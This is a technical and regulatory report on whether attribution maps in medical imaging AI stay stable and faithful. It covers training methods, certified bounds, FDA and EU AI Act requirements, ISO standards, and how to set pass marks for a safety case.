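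A β-smoothed map may no longer describe the model that made the diagnosis. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) replaced the ReLU units of a trained ResNet-50 with rounded ones. The altered network's maps were almost perfectly stable, but its accuracy at classifying photographs from ten classes fell from 77% to 10%, which is what guessing would achieve.

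A smoothed network that can't make the diagnosis is a poor source for the map, because the clinician reads the map as an account of the diagnosis. This holds even though, as Dombrowski and colleagues would presumably point out, nobody uses the smoothed network to classify anything. Milder smoothing may impair the network's diagnoses less. A maker can find out by running the smoothed network on the test images and reporting how often it agrees with the deployed one. SmoothGrad has an advantage here because it always uses the deployed network, although the maker should still check that the network gives the same diagnosis for the noisy copies.

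### Training the model for stable maps

If the maker trains the network with rounded units from the start, the smoothed network is the deployed one and the mismatch disappears. Mehrpanah and colleagues compared this with several other ways of training. They measured sensitivity as the largest change they could produce in the map, on a scale where 2 is a complete reversal, with a penalty if the network's output also changed. These are their results for ResNet-50.

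| Training | Accuracy | Map sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Ordinary, with units rounded afterwards | 10% | 0.00 |
| Rounded units from the start | 75% | 0.10 |
| Training on attacked images | 78% | 0.21 |
| Penalty on steep gradients | 84% | 0.11 |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

The paper recommends the method in the last row, which is to train with a learning rate that is nearly too high for stable training. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights, and a rate this high pushes the network towards solutions with less curvature. This adds no training time, whereas the penalty on steep gradients made training about four times slower.

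The gain in both accuracy and stability may partly reflect a weak starting point. An accuracy of 77% on ten classes is low, so the ordinary network may have had a poorly chosen learning rate. A commercial developer has probably already tuned the rate for accuracy and may gain little. The networks were also trained from scratch on a small collection of photographs, while medical developers often start from a network that someone else has trained.

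The benefit may not extend to products that show a transformer's attention weights as the map. These weights must add up to 1, and Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the more an attention layer can concentrate them on a few patches, the further an attack can move them. A high learning rate allows more concentration, so it made these maps *less* stable. Replacing the attention mechanism fixed this in some of their experiments, but it requires retraining the model from scratch.

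Other methods put the map into the training goal directly. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, start from the observation that if every map closely resembles its own image, two nearly identical images must have similar maps. For each training image, their program searches for the altered copy $\tilde{x}$ that makes the second term of this formula as large as possible, and then trains the network to reduce the total:

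$$L = L_C(\tilde{x}) + \lambda \log\left(1 + e^{\,d(g_y,\,\tilde{x}) - d(g_r,\,\tilde{x})}\right).$$

$L_C$ is again the penalty for wrong answers, $g_y$ is the gradient map for the right answer, $g_r$ is the map for the strongest wrong answer, and $d$ measures how much a map differs from the image. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the overlap between the top pixels before and after an attack rose from 40% to 93%, but accuracy fell from 95.3% to 89.8%. On photographs of flowers, the overlap rose from 38% to 80% and accuracy fell by less than a point. On pictures of house numbers, the overlap barely rose. The loss of accuracy therefore has to be measured for each product, and a loss of five points would be hard to justify in a diagnostic system.

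For medical images, though, training the map to resemble the image may have a worse drawback than the loss of accuracy. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) argue in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* that this shifts the map away from objects darker than their surroundings. A pneumothorax is such an object on a chest X-ray, so the training could produce stable maps that mark the ribs instead.

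Their own method has a similar flaw. It trains the network to concentrate the map for the right answer on a few pixels, on the grounds that objects in photographs are rigid and usually fill a small part of the picture. It also penalises changes more heavily where the original score was high. The maps were about 3% to 9% more stable than those of earlier methods on digits, clothing, flowers and traffic signs. But fluid in the lungs is neither rigid nor small, and a map trained to be compact could leave out much of it.

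During training, both methods give the network a second goal that concerns its map. Heo and colleagues produced their false maps the same way, and although their intention was different, a hospital has no way to check a maker's intention. A maker that trains for stable maps should therefore repeat the removal tests afterwards to show that the network still depends on what the new maps mark.

The most encouraging medical result comes from X-rays of broken bones. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) retrained only the last layer of six networks to detect fractures. One was a standard network, and the other five were robust networks, which others had trained to resist attacks on their predictions. Orthopaedic surgeons marked the important points on 69 X-rays. The top 5% of pixels in the standard network's gradient map covered 10% of those points, compared with 17%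 to 33% for the robust networks. With integrated gradients, the standard network's map covered under 4%, less than the 5% expected from randomly chosen pixels.

Najafi and colleagues conclude that robust models give explanations closer to clinical reasoning. The gap between the robust networks and the standard one is large, but they differed in design as well as in robustness, and the standard network was also the least accurate on unaltered X-rays (93.5%, against 97.6% or more). Coverage did not follow robustness closely either, since the network with the best gradient maps ranked only fourth under attack. Fractures also lie on the edges of bones, and the surgeons' review found that the gradient maps often followed bone contours. A map that traced every edge might therefore score well, so the study needed a comparison like the fixed average picture that Arun and colleagues used. The study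 also measured localisation and gives no figures for how far the maps moved under attack.

### Proven bounds

Even after testing and training, a better search might find a worse change. A mathematical guarantee would rule that out for changes up to a stated size. Most earlier guarantees covered one similarity score for the whole map, which gives little information about any particular spot. Anani and colleagues provide a guarantee for each pixel, for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels.

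Their software adds random noise to the image 100 times, makes a map of each copy and notes which pixels are among the top $K$ per cent. If a pixel is in that group with a probability above 75%, the software certifies it as important. If it is outside the group with a probability above 75%, the software certifies it as unimportant. All other pixels turn grey, meaning that there is no guarantee. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.15$, no change to the image smaller than

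$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

can alter a certified pixel's label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Because the software estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

A limit of 0.10 is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every pixel of a grey image by 2 levels out of 255 has a size of 1.76, which is 17 times the limit. Rounding the pixels to whole grey levels, as happens when the file is saved, has a size of about 0.25. The guarantee therefore covers neither this rounding nor the worst-case test described earlier. Covering a size of 1.76 at the same 75% threshold would require noise with a standard deviation of 2.6 times the entire brightness range, which would leave nothing of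 the image.

Many common methods have almost no guarantee even at this size. Anani and colleagues computed pixel-level maps on a ResNet-18 and could certify close to 0% of pixels for gradients, integrated gradients, gradient × input and guided backpropagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the effect, did best.

A map can also be certified without being informative. Gradient maps calculated at the network's last spatial layer had very high certification rates because they showed nearly the same grid pattern for every image, but they located objects no better than chance. The certificates are useful for comparing methods, but at present a hospital can't rely on them as protection.

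The 2026 theorem by Mehrpanah and colleagues shows that, under idealised assumptions, a higher learning rate lowers the expected curvature, but it gives no limit for any one patient's map.

### Showing no map

A map that clinicians never see can't mislead them. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians mainly need help in judging whether to rely on a particular result, and that explanations produced after the fact are the wrong tool for this. They propose showing three things instead:

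- *Calibrated confidence.* Of all the patients to whom the system gives an 80% chance of disease, about 80% should have it.
- *Out-of-distribution alerts.* The system warns the clinician when an image is unlike those it learned from, such as a child's X-ray in a system trained on adults.
- *Reference cases.* The clinician sees relevant earlier cases for comparison.

Their argument has not been tested in a trial, but some of the evidence already described supports it. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, confidence was better than the position of the map at flagging wrong results. Radiologists also did better with retrieved images than with maps when the AI was right.

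These displays can also mislead. Calibration depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a maker calibrates a system where 20% of patients have the disease, and a hospital uses it where only 5% do. If the disease looks the same in both places, a displayed 50% would mean an actual probability of about 17%. The hospital has to recalibrate the system with its own patients, and check it again when its patient population changes. An attacker can also alter the confidence, as Zhang, Chao and colleagues showed.

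*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) raises a more fundamental objection to maps and similar explanations. It argues that if an explanation matched the model completely, the model would not be a black box, so any explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. It concludes that experts should instead verify the system's results against established knowledge and real outcomes. This standard for explanations is too strict, because a map that marks a chest drain is a very incomplete account of a network but can still reveal that the network is relying on the wrong feature.

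A model that is interpretable by design avoids the problem because its explanation is the calculation itself. This is often realistic for tables of clinical values. A logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted values, and a clinician can read every weight. An interpretable model would also make it harder for a dishonest maker to mislead people, because anyone who could read the bank's formula in the example by Anders and colleagues would ask what the strange term with the factor of 1000 was for. Interpretable design is more difficult for images. A system could score named findings, such as a nodule's size and edge shape, and combine the scores by a visible rule, but a neural network would probably still have to produce those scores.

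The best defence of maps is that clinicians need some way to question a result. "Pneumothorax, 94%" doesn't show a radiologist what the network based its result on. If the network relies on chest drains, its confidence may still be well calibrated at a hospital where most patients with a pneumothorax already have one. The patients it missed would be those without drains, and no alert would sound. A faithful map could show that the network was relying on drains.

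But this doesn't mean every clinician should see a map for every patient. In the Michigan trial, the maps showed the model's fault and still gave no reliable protection. People who examine hundreds of maps together and have time to run removal tests are best placed to spot a dependence on chest drains, and they can do so without showing the maps on the clinical screen. A clinician who needs to know *where* the system has found disease is better served by a box or outline from a network trained to locate it, because ordinary accuracy tests can cover the location and the radiologist can look at the spot and disagree.

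The table matches the protections to the three routes by which a map can become corrupted.

| Protection | Tampering with the image | Ordinary degradation | Model tuned by its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and signed files | Strong, if the AI system rejects unsigned files | Can reveal later compression, but not a poor scan | None |
| Detecting altered pixels | Partial, with many false alarms | May flag very poor images | None |
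| Smoothing the map | Partial, even if the attacker knows of it | Good, if the smoothed map stays faithful | Weak, since the maker can tune the smoothed map too |
| Training for stable maps | Partial | Probably partial | None, and it can hide the tuning |
| Proven bounds | Complete, but only for tiny changes | None in practice | None |
| Confidence, alerts and reference cases instead of a map | Removes the false map, but not the risk of an altered diagnosis | Removes the false map, and alerts may flag poor images | Removes the false map, but does not expose the hidden fault |
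| Model interpretable by design | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Strong, if outsiders can inspect the model |

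## What regulators and technical standards require

No US or EU rule requires a maker to measure whether its attribution maps are stable, and none limits how much a map may change. Binding rules on the safety and cybersecurity of medical devices exist in both jurisdictions, but they mainly address wrong results, and a change that alters the map but not the diagnosis does not make the result wrong. To judge how much protection a rule offers, a buyer needs to know whether it calls for an explanation, whether the maker must test that explanation, and whether the rule covers a map that changes while the diagnosis stays the same.

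### The US condition about reviewing a recommendation

US law has a condition about explanations, but it doesn't apply to software that analyses images. In 2016, Congress excluded decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, interprets these criteria. It replaced a version issued about three weeks earlier.

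Software that analyses a medical image or a pattern such as an electrocardiogram fails the first criterion, so AI that reads chest X-rays is a medical device however well it explains its results. The guidance doesn't require such a device to have an attribution map, because the fourth criterion only helps decide which software is exempt from regulation.

The condition matters more for tables of clinical values. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided it meets the other criteria. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is also a device, partly because the clinician has to act too quickly to review anything.

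For software that can qualify, the FDA recommends identifying the inputs, describing in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and flagging missing or corrupted patient data. In one FDA example, a program uses the radiologist's report and the patient's record to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion, partly because the clinician cannot see "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A ranked list of SHAP scores would be an obvious way to show them.

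However, the guidance does not recommend testing whether such a list is true. It mentions only that some developers may need usability testing, which can show whether clinicians understand the list but not whether the model relied on those variables. Developers therefore have an incentive to make the list convincing, whether or not it is true, because a convincing list can help a product avoid FDA review altogether. A false list would not meet the legal condition, because nobody could use it to review the basis of a recommendation. But the developer normally decides whether its software qualifies, so an outsider may never check.

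### What the FDA asks of imaging AI

The strongest existing US test of a display comes from the FDA's binding 2020 rule on medical image analysers, which requires makers to show in a study that the device improves readers' performance. If the readers see the product's attribution maps, the study measures the combined effect of the maps and everything else on the screen. It would not normally show what happens when a map has moved, because the readers see ordinary images.

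The FDA is preparing more detailed advice. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers what makers should submit for devices that contain AI. It has an appendix on usability evaluation and an example of a model card, a short summary of a model's data, performance and limits. Because users see the attribution map, a maker following the draft would have reason to test whether clinicians understand it. The draft also lists model evasion as a security threat, describing it as altering an input to cause an incorrect classification. That description doesn't cover an alteration that changes only the map, not the classification. The draft is not yet in effect, and the final version, which will only be a recommendation, is on the FDA's "B-list", the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda.

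The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published joint transparency principles for machine learning devices in June 2024. The principles encourage makers to tell users about a model's logic when that information is available, and they define explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. Under this definition, a map that is wrong but easy to understand could count as highly explainable. The principles are not legally binding and do not specify any tests.

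Cybersecurity rules have more weight. Since 2023, US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity. The FDA issued the accompanying guidance in September 2023 and revised it in June 2025 to cover this law. The guidance rates security risk by exploitability instead of probability, on the grounds that past incidents can't predict how often attackers will strike.

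A maker that rated the risk by probability could point out that nobody has reported an attack on an attribution map in a hospital, and put the risk close to zero. Exploitability depends instead on how easily someone could carry out the attack, and the laboratory attacks described earlier show that it is fairly easy for anyone with access to the image files and the model. The guidance doesn't mention attribution maps, but a reviewer could reasonably cite it when asking for a worst-case test. It gives less reason to test the effects of ordinary compression, and no reason to check the effects of the maker's own tuning.

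### When the EU's AI Act will apply

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment under the Medical Device Regulation, as most diagnostic software does. The assessor is a notified body, a private or public organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices before sale.

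The Act's requirements will apply to medical devices from **2 August 2028**, a year later than originally planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the date because the technical standards and national authorities that the Act depends on were not ready.

Many products will remain exempt after that date, because a system already on the market has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union clarified that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a maker that sells one unit before August 2028 can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may matter to public hospitals. A hospital that buys a system in 2027 therefore can't assume the Act has made its maps safer.

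### Articles 13, 14 and 15

Articles 13 to 15 deal with transparency, human oversight and robustness. The 2026 amendment left their wording unchanged.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, in the official text as of 27 July 2026, requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A system with no attribution map can therefore comply, and the article doesn't expressly require anyone to test a map if there is one.

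Another clause of Article 13 may be more useful. It requires the instructions to disclose known or foreseeable circumstances in which intended use of the system could create a risk to health. If a maker's tests show that compression moves the map to the wrong lung, this clause arguably obliges the maker to warn users. A maker that has run no tests knows of nothing to disclose, but after years of published research it would struggle to argue that the problem was unforeseeable.

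The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to requiring attribution maps. It requires that the people who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", and an attribution map is one such tool. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the article's term for over-reliance, and to override the system. A false map beside a correct diagnosis may cause the opposite error, leading a clinician to override a sound result.

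It is also unclear how to check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests are poorly suited to this requirement, which depends partly on what the overseers understand. Checking only that a map is present would be a poor substitute, because maps gave no reliable protection against a biased model in the Michigan trial.

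Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". Whether this covers tampering that changes only the map depends on whether the map is an "output". The term could mean anything the system produces for the clinician, or only the diagnosis. The broader reading seems better, because the Act elsewhere counts "content" among a system's outputs and clinicians use the map in their decisions.

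But the article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake", and a prediction-preserving change doesn't make the model's diagnosis wrong. This doesn't settle the matter, since adversarial examples are only one of the listed threats that makers must address where appropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes robustness in terms of unintended changes in a model's outputs, so it leaves the same question open. A court or an official guideline will have to answer it.

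A separate paragraph covers ordinary degradation and requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The rule on tampering does not cover a maker's own tuning, because the maker is not an unauthorised third party. None of the three articles sets a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

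### How the AI Act fits with the Medical Device Regulation

Until August 2028, the main protection in Europe is *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021. It requires software to be repeatable, reliable and able to perform as intended, but it doesn't require explanations. It also requires the maker to manage risks in a set order, first trying to remove them by design, then adding protective measures, and only then relying on warnings. For an unstable map, this would mean considering a steadier method or no map at all before adding a warning to the manual.

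The MDR also prohibits misleading claims about a device's performance, including claims that it has properties it lacks. A maker that tuned its maps to hide the model's reliance on chest drains, and then advertised them as showing what the model relied on, would probably break this rule, but the violation would be hard to detect.

The AI Act should make that easier. From August 2028, a notified body that assesses a high-risk device will have access to the training data and can demand further tests. As a last resort, it can also examine the trained model. Heo and colleagues thought a regulator would need this kind of access, but it will help only if the assessor has a reason to use it and staff who know how. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reports that notified bodies have already raised concerns about resources under the separate reform of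 the device rules.

Device makers won't have to go through two entirely separate processes. The Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), which brings together national authorities, says in non-binding guidance that both laws can apply to the same device and that one notified body can assess it under both. The group also recommends a single set of technical documentation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. That documentation could include tests of the attribution map.

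The arrangement may still change. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where makers can skip parts of the AI Act, including Articles 13 to 15, because other product law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act's list where these articles don't apply directly. The July 2026 amendment made that move for machinery but not for medical devices.

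### Technical standards

ISO 14971:2019 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It requires the maker to identify what could go wrong, estimate each risk, reduce it where necessary and monitor the device after sale. The standard is voluntary, but the FDA recognises it, and EU law treats a device that follows the harmonised European version as meeting the MDR requirements that the standard covers.

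The standard leaves it to the maker to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that a hospital's compression settings move the map to the wrong lung for 1 patient in 100, and that 1 in 200 of those patients comes to serious harm as a result. The risk per patient is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{200} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}.$$

A maker that accepts a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious harm can sell the product as it is, while one that accepts only 1 in 100,000 has to change it, and both can comply with the standard.

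A stability test can provide the first of these fractions, but the second would have to come from a trial with clinicians, and no published trial has measured it for altered maps of medical images. When a maker can't estimate the probability of a harm, the standard still requires it to list the possible consequences and take them into account. This stops the maker from treating a risk of unknown probability as zero, but only if the maker has identified the risk.

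ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes methods for explaining AI systems and the purposes they suit. It covers AI in general, not medicine specifically. It is a technical specification, which ISO publishes when a subject is still developing or experts haven't agreed on a full standard. It can help a maker choose an explanation method, but it doesn't set a threshold that an attribution map must meet.

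The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess robustness. Part 2, a full standard from 2023, explains how to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that a network behaves in a certain way for every input within a given range. A third part, on statistical methods, was still in development in 2025. The series mainly concerns the network's output. A tester could apply the same methods to an attribution map by treating it as the output, but would have to choose how much the map may change.

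### No measurable limit

The table gives the position for each rule. "Possibly" means that the wording could cover the problem but doesn't mention it.

| Rule | Date and force | Calls for an explanation? | Requires a test of the explanation? | Covers a changed map beside an unchanged diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support guidance | January 2026, non-binding | Yes, for software that escapes device regulation, which excludes image analysis | No, though some developers may need usability tests | No |
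| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | January 2025, draft | Encourages transparency | Usability only | Not specifically |
| Joint transparency principles | June 2024, non-binding | Encourages one | No | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | September 2023, revised June 2025; non-binding, but supports a binding law | No | No | Possibly, for tampering |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Binding on devices from August 2028 | Only "where applicable" | No | Possibly, as a risk to disclose |
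| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on devices from August 2028 | Mentions interpretation tools as an example | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on devices from August 2028 | No | No | Possibly, if a map is an "output" |
| Medical Device Regulation | Binding since May 2021 | No | Only as part of general validation | Possibly, through risk management |
| ISO 14971 | 2019, voluntary | No | Only if the maker identifies the risk | Only if the maker identifies the risk |
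| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | 2025, voluntary | Describes methods | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | 2021 and 2023, voluntary | No | No | No, though its methods could be adapted |

A vendor's statement that its product "complies with the AI Act" or "follows ISO 14971" is therefore not evidence that its attribution maps are stable, so the buyer has to ask for the test results.

### Should there be a specific requirement?

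The argument for relying on general risk management is that it already covers misleading attribution maps. ISO 14971 and the MDR require manufacturers to address foreseeable risks, and this risk is foreseeable because researchers have been publishing attacks on attribution maps since 2017. Manufacturers can also adapt risk management to how clinicians use the map, whereas a single legal limit would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others.

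A numerical limit would also be easy to meet without improving the maps. Repetto and colleagues found that different measures rank the same attribution methods differently, so the choice of measure could determine which products pass. Makers could meet a limit by blurring their maps or by choosing a method that depends little on what the network has learned.

Requiring makers to test their maps would also add to their costs. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support, including the chairman of a Senate committee, argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back innovation. European makers already face two overlapping laws. If a new test were expensive, some makers might remove their maps. Losing poor maps would do no harm, but some makers might also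 remove maps that help people find faults in a model.

These are good arguments against a fixed limit, but they don't show that general risk management is working. Risk management depends on the maker looking for misleading maps, and the usual accuracy tests can't detect them because a misleading map doesn't change the diagnosis. Even researchers seldom measure the quality of their maps, and there is little reason to assume that companies do so more often when nobody asks them to. A maker also has a commercial reason not to test, since the results could discredit a display that customers like.

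The law adds to the problem by encouraging explanations without requiring anyone to check them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives makers a reason to offer interpretation tools, and the FDA's fourth criterion for clinical decision support software favors products that show their key variables. Regulators who encourage these displays should also ask for evidence that they are accurate.

The better-supported option is to require makers to test their maps and publish the results, without setting a universal pass mark. Any maker that shows clinicians an attribution map would report how much the map changes under a stated perturbation budget and under ordinary compression, using at least two measures. The report would also have to include a test of faithfulness, to stop makers from gaming the stability results. This would cost far less than a clinical trial, and hospitals could compare products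 even though they use the maps differently. A dishonest maker could still tune its model, but an assessor would have figures to check.

Regulators could introduce most of this without new legislation. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request standards that help makers comply with the AI Act and product law together, and to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on applying the two. Those documents could specify whether a map counts as an output and describe a standard test. The FDA could do the same in its final guidance on AI-enabled devices. A hospital can bind the vendor sooner by writing the test into its purchase contract.

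## Setting pass marks and writing the safety case

To judge from test results whether a map is safe to use, someone has to decide how good the results must be, and say what they prove and for which patients. A safety case sets this out in writing, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and healthcare has since adopted it.

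### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claim is what the reader should believe, the evidence is the test results and records, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Suppose a vendor claims that its maps are reliable and gives as evidence their average SSIM of 0.9 after compression. The vendor still needs an argument connecting the similarity of two pictures to a radiologist's decision, because a map could score 0.9 and still have moved off a small tumour.

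*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) provides a method for building the argument. The method is to start from the hazards of the whole system, work out what the machine learning component must do to control them, and turn this into measurable requirements. It then continues through data, training, verification and deployment, with a template argument for each stage.

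Turning a hazard into a measurable requirement is the step that matters most for attribution maps. In an example from self-driving cars, the component must identify pedestrians in their correct position. The measurable requirement is that the box around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits. Under AMLAS, interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if it has a clear link to a safety outcome. A map used to choose a biopsy site plainly has that link.

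Explanations can also serve as evidence that a model is safe. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021), which shares two authors with AMLAS, shows this with a system that advises when to take patients off a ventilator. It concludes that explanations are valuable evidence but can't establish safety on their own. The standards of Britain's National Health Service already require a hazard log and a clinical safety case, but they don't define what evidence of interpretability should look like. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes filling this gap with SHAP scores, Grad-CAM maps and similar outputs.

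Using an attribution map as evidence in the safety case could become circular, because the map is evidence about the model only if it is faithful. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that the map is faithful, supported by its own evidence.

### An illustration: choosing where to biopsy

A hypothetical tool flags suspected lung cancer on chest X-rays. The patient then has a CT scan, and the tool's attribution map helps the radiologist choose which shadow on the scan to sample. The tool's test results are also hypothetical.

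The top claim has to be specific. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that it name the model version, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk. For the biopsy tool, it could read:

> Version 3.1 of the tool marks a region that covers the lesion in adults who have one suspected lung cancer 1 to 5 cm across and are X-rayed on either of the hospital's two scanners. The region still covers the lesion after the hospital compresses the image, and after the worst change of up to 2 grey levels that a stated search can find without changing the diagnosis. Under each condition, the region fails to cover the lesion in fewer than 1 patient in 100.

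The table breaks this down into smaller claims and adds what a safe display also needs.

| Claim | Evidence | Pass mark | Origin of the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map finds the lesion | Maps of 300 unaltered X-rays, compared with experts' outlines | Covers the lesion in all 300 | Proposal |
| Ordinary degradation doesn't move it off | The same comparison after the hospital's compression | Covers the lesion in all 300 | Proposal |
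| Tampering doesn't move it off | Worst-case search, with a budget of 2 levels out of 255 | Covers the lesion in all 300 | Budget from Repetto and colleagues, the rest a proposal |
| The map depends on what the network learned | Randomising the weights | Changes the map more than switching patients does | Arun and colleagues |
| The score depends on the marked region | Hiding that region, then others of the same shape | The marked region matters most in 95% of X-rays | Proposal |
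| An altered map doesn't mislead radiologists | A trial with original and altered maps | Correct choices fall by less than 5 percentage points | Proposal |

Even the two pass marks with a published source are not proven safety limits. Repetto and colleagues chose 2 levels for an experiment, and Arun and colleagues' criterion can be too lenient. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a limit on pixel values means little until someone translates it into real conditions. A tester could do this by X-raying the same test object twice and measuring how much the pixel values differ. If two ordinary exposures differ by more than the limit, the limit is too small to represent routine use.

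"Covers the lesion" also needs a definition, because otherwise a map that coloured the whole chest would always pass. One proposal is that the marked region must contain the experts' entire outline, extend no more than 1 cm beyond it, and be the only marked region. The maker would have to fix in advance how strong a colour counts as marked.

This rule would be hard for coarse maps to meet, even on unaltered X-rays. If a Grad-CAM map has cells 2.5 cm wide and a 2 cm lesion is centred where four cells meet, colouring all four produces a 5 cm square that extends 1.5 cm beyond the lesion on each side.

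The 1 cm and 1 in 100 limits are judgements. AMLAS suggests deriving such limits from the performance of an existing system, from existing standards or from the views of experts and users. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) reports that there are no standardised metrics for evaluating clinical explanations, so standards offer little help and the limits have to come from experts and current practice. A map that misses 1 lesion in 100 could easily make biopsies less safe if radiologists without the map choose the wrong shadow for 1 patient in 1,000, but it might help if they choose wrongly for 5 in 100.

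### Who supplies the evidence

A hospital can't produce all of this evidence itself. A framework that Savage and colleagues published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in August 2026 divides the work among developers, vendors and hospitals. According to OC Academy's summary, *Explainable AI Framework to Bridge the Clinical Trust Gap* (2026), developers build robust models and validate them rigorously, vendors fit the explanations into the hospital's existing image archive, and hospitals provide governance, monitoring and training.

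For the biopsy tool, the developer would run the worst-case search and the weight and removal tests, because these need access to the model. The vendor would show that the map on the hospital's screen matches the one the developer tested. The hospital would test its own compression and scanners. The developer would then be testing its own model, which gives no protection against a tuned model. AMLAS requires evidence that verification was independent of development, so an outside laboratory should run the developer's tests or at least repeat some of them.

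The developer's results should come with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the map. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist for this purpose:

- *What the map explains:* the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature and how the software displays the scores, and the baseline.
- *How the method works:* what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling design, the mathematical properties the method satisfies, and its approximations and random seeds.
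- *What supports it:* a sanity check such as randomising the weights, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known failures that could apply.

A completed checklist can be as short as one paragraph. One example, for integrated gradients on a photograph classifier, lists a blurred baseline, 200 integration steps and a stability score of 0.18. That score doesn't show whether a map would stay on a tumour, so a hospital should also ask for the coverage results. The checklist is a proposal, not a ratified standard.

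### What 300 X-rays can prove

If the map fails for a proportion $p$ of patients, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 randomly chosen patients is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

No failures in 300 therefore puts the limit at just under 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of patients.

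Requiring a perfect score can fail good tools. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.1% still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. A larger test can allow a few failures and still show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

| Patients tested | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
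| 300 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 46% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose a vendor finds one failure in 300 patients, tests another 173 without a failure, and reports one failure in 473. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 7.5% chance of passing this way instead of 5%, and the chance would rise with each further extension.

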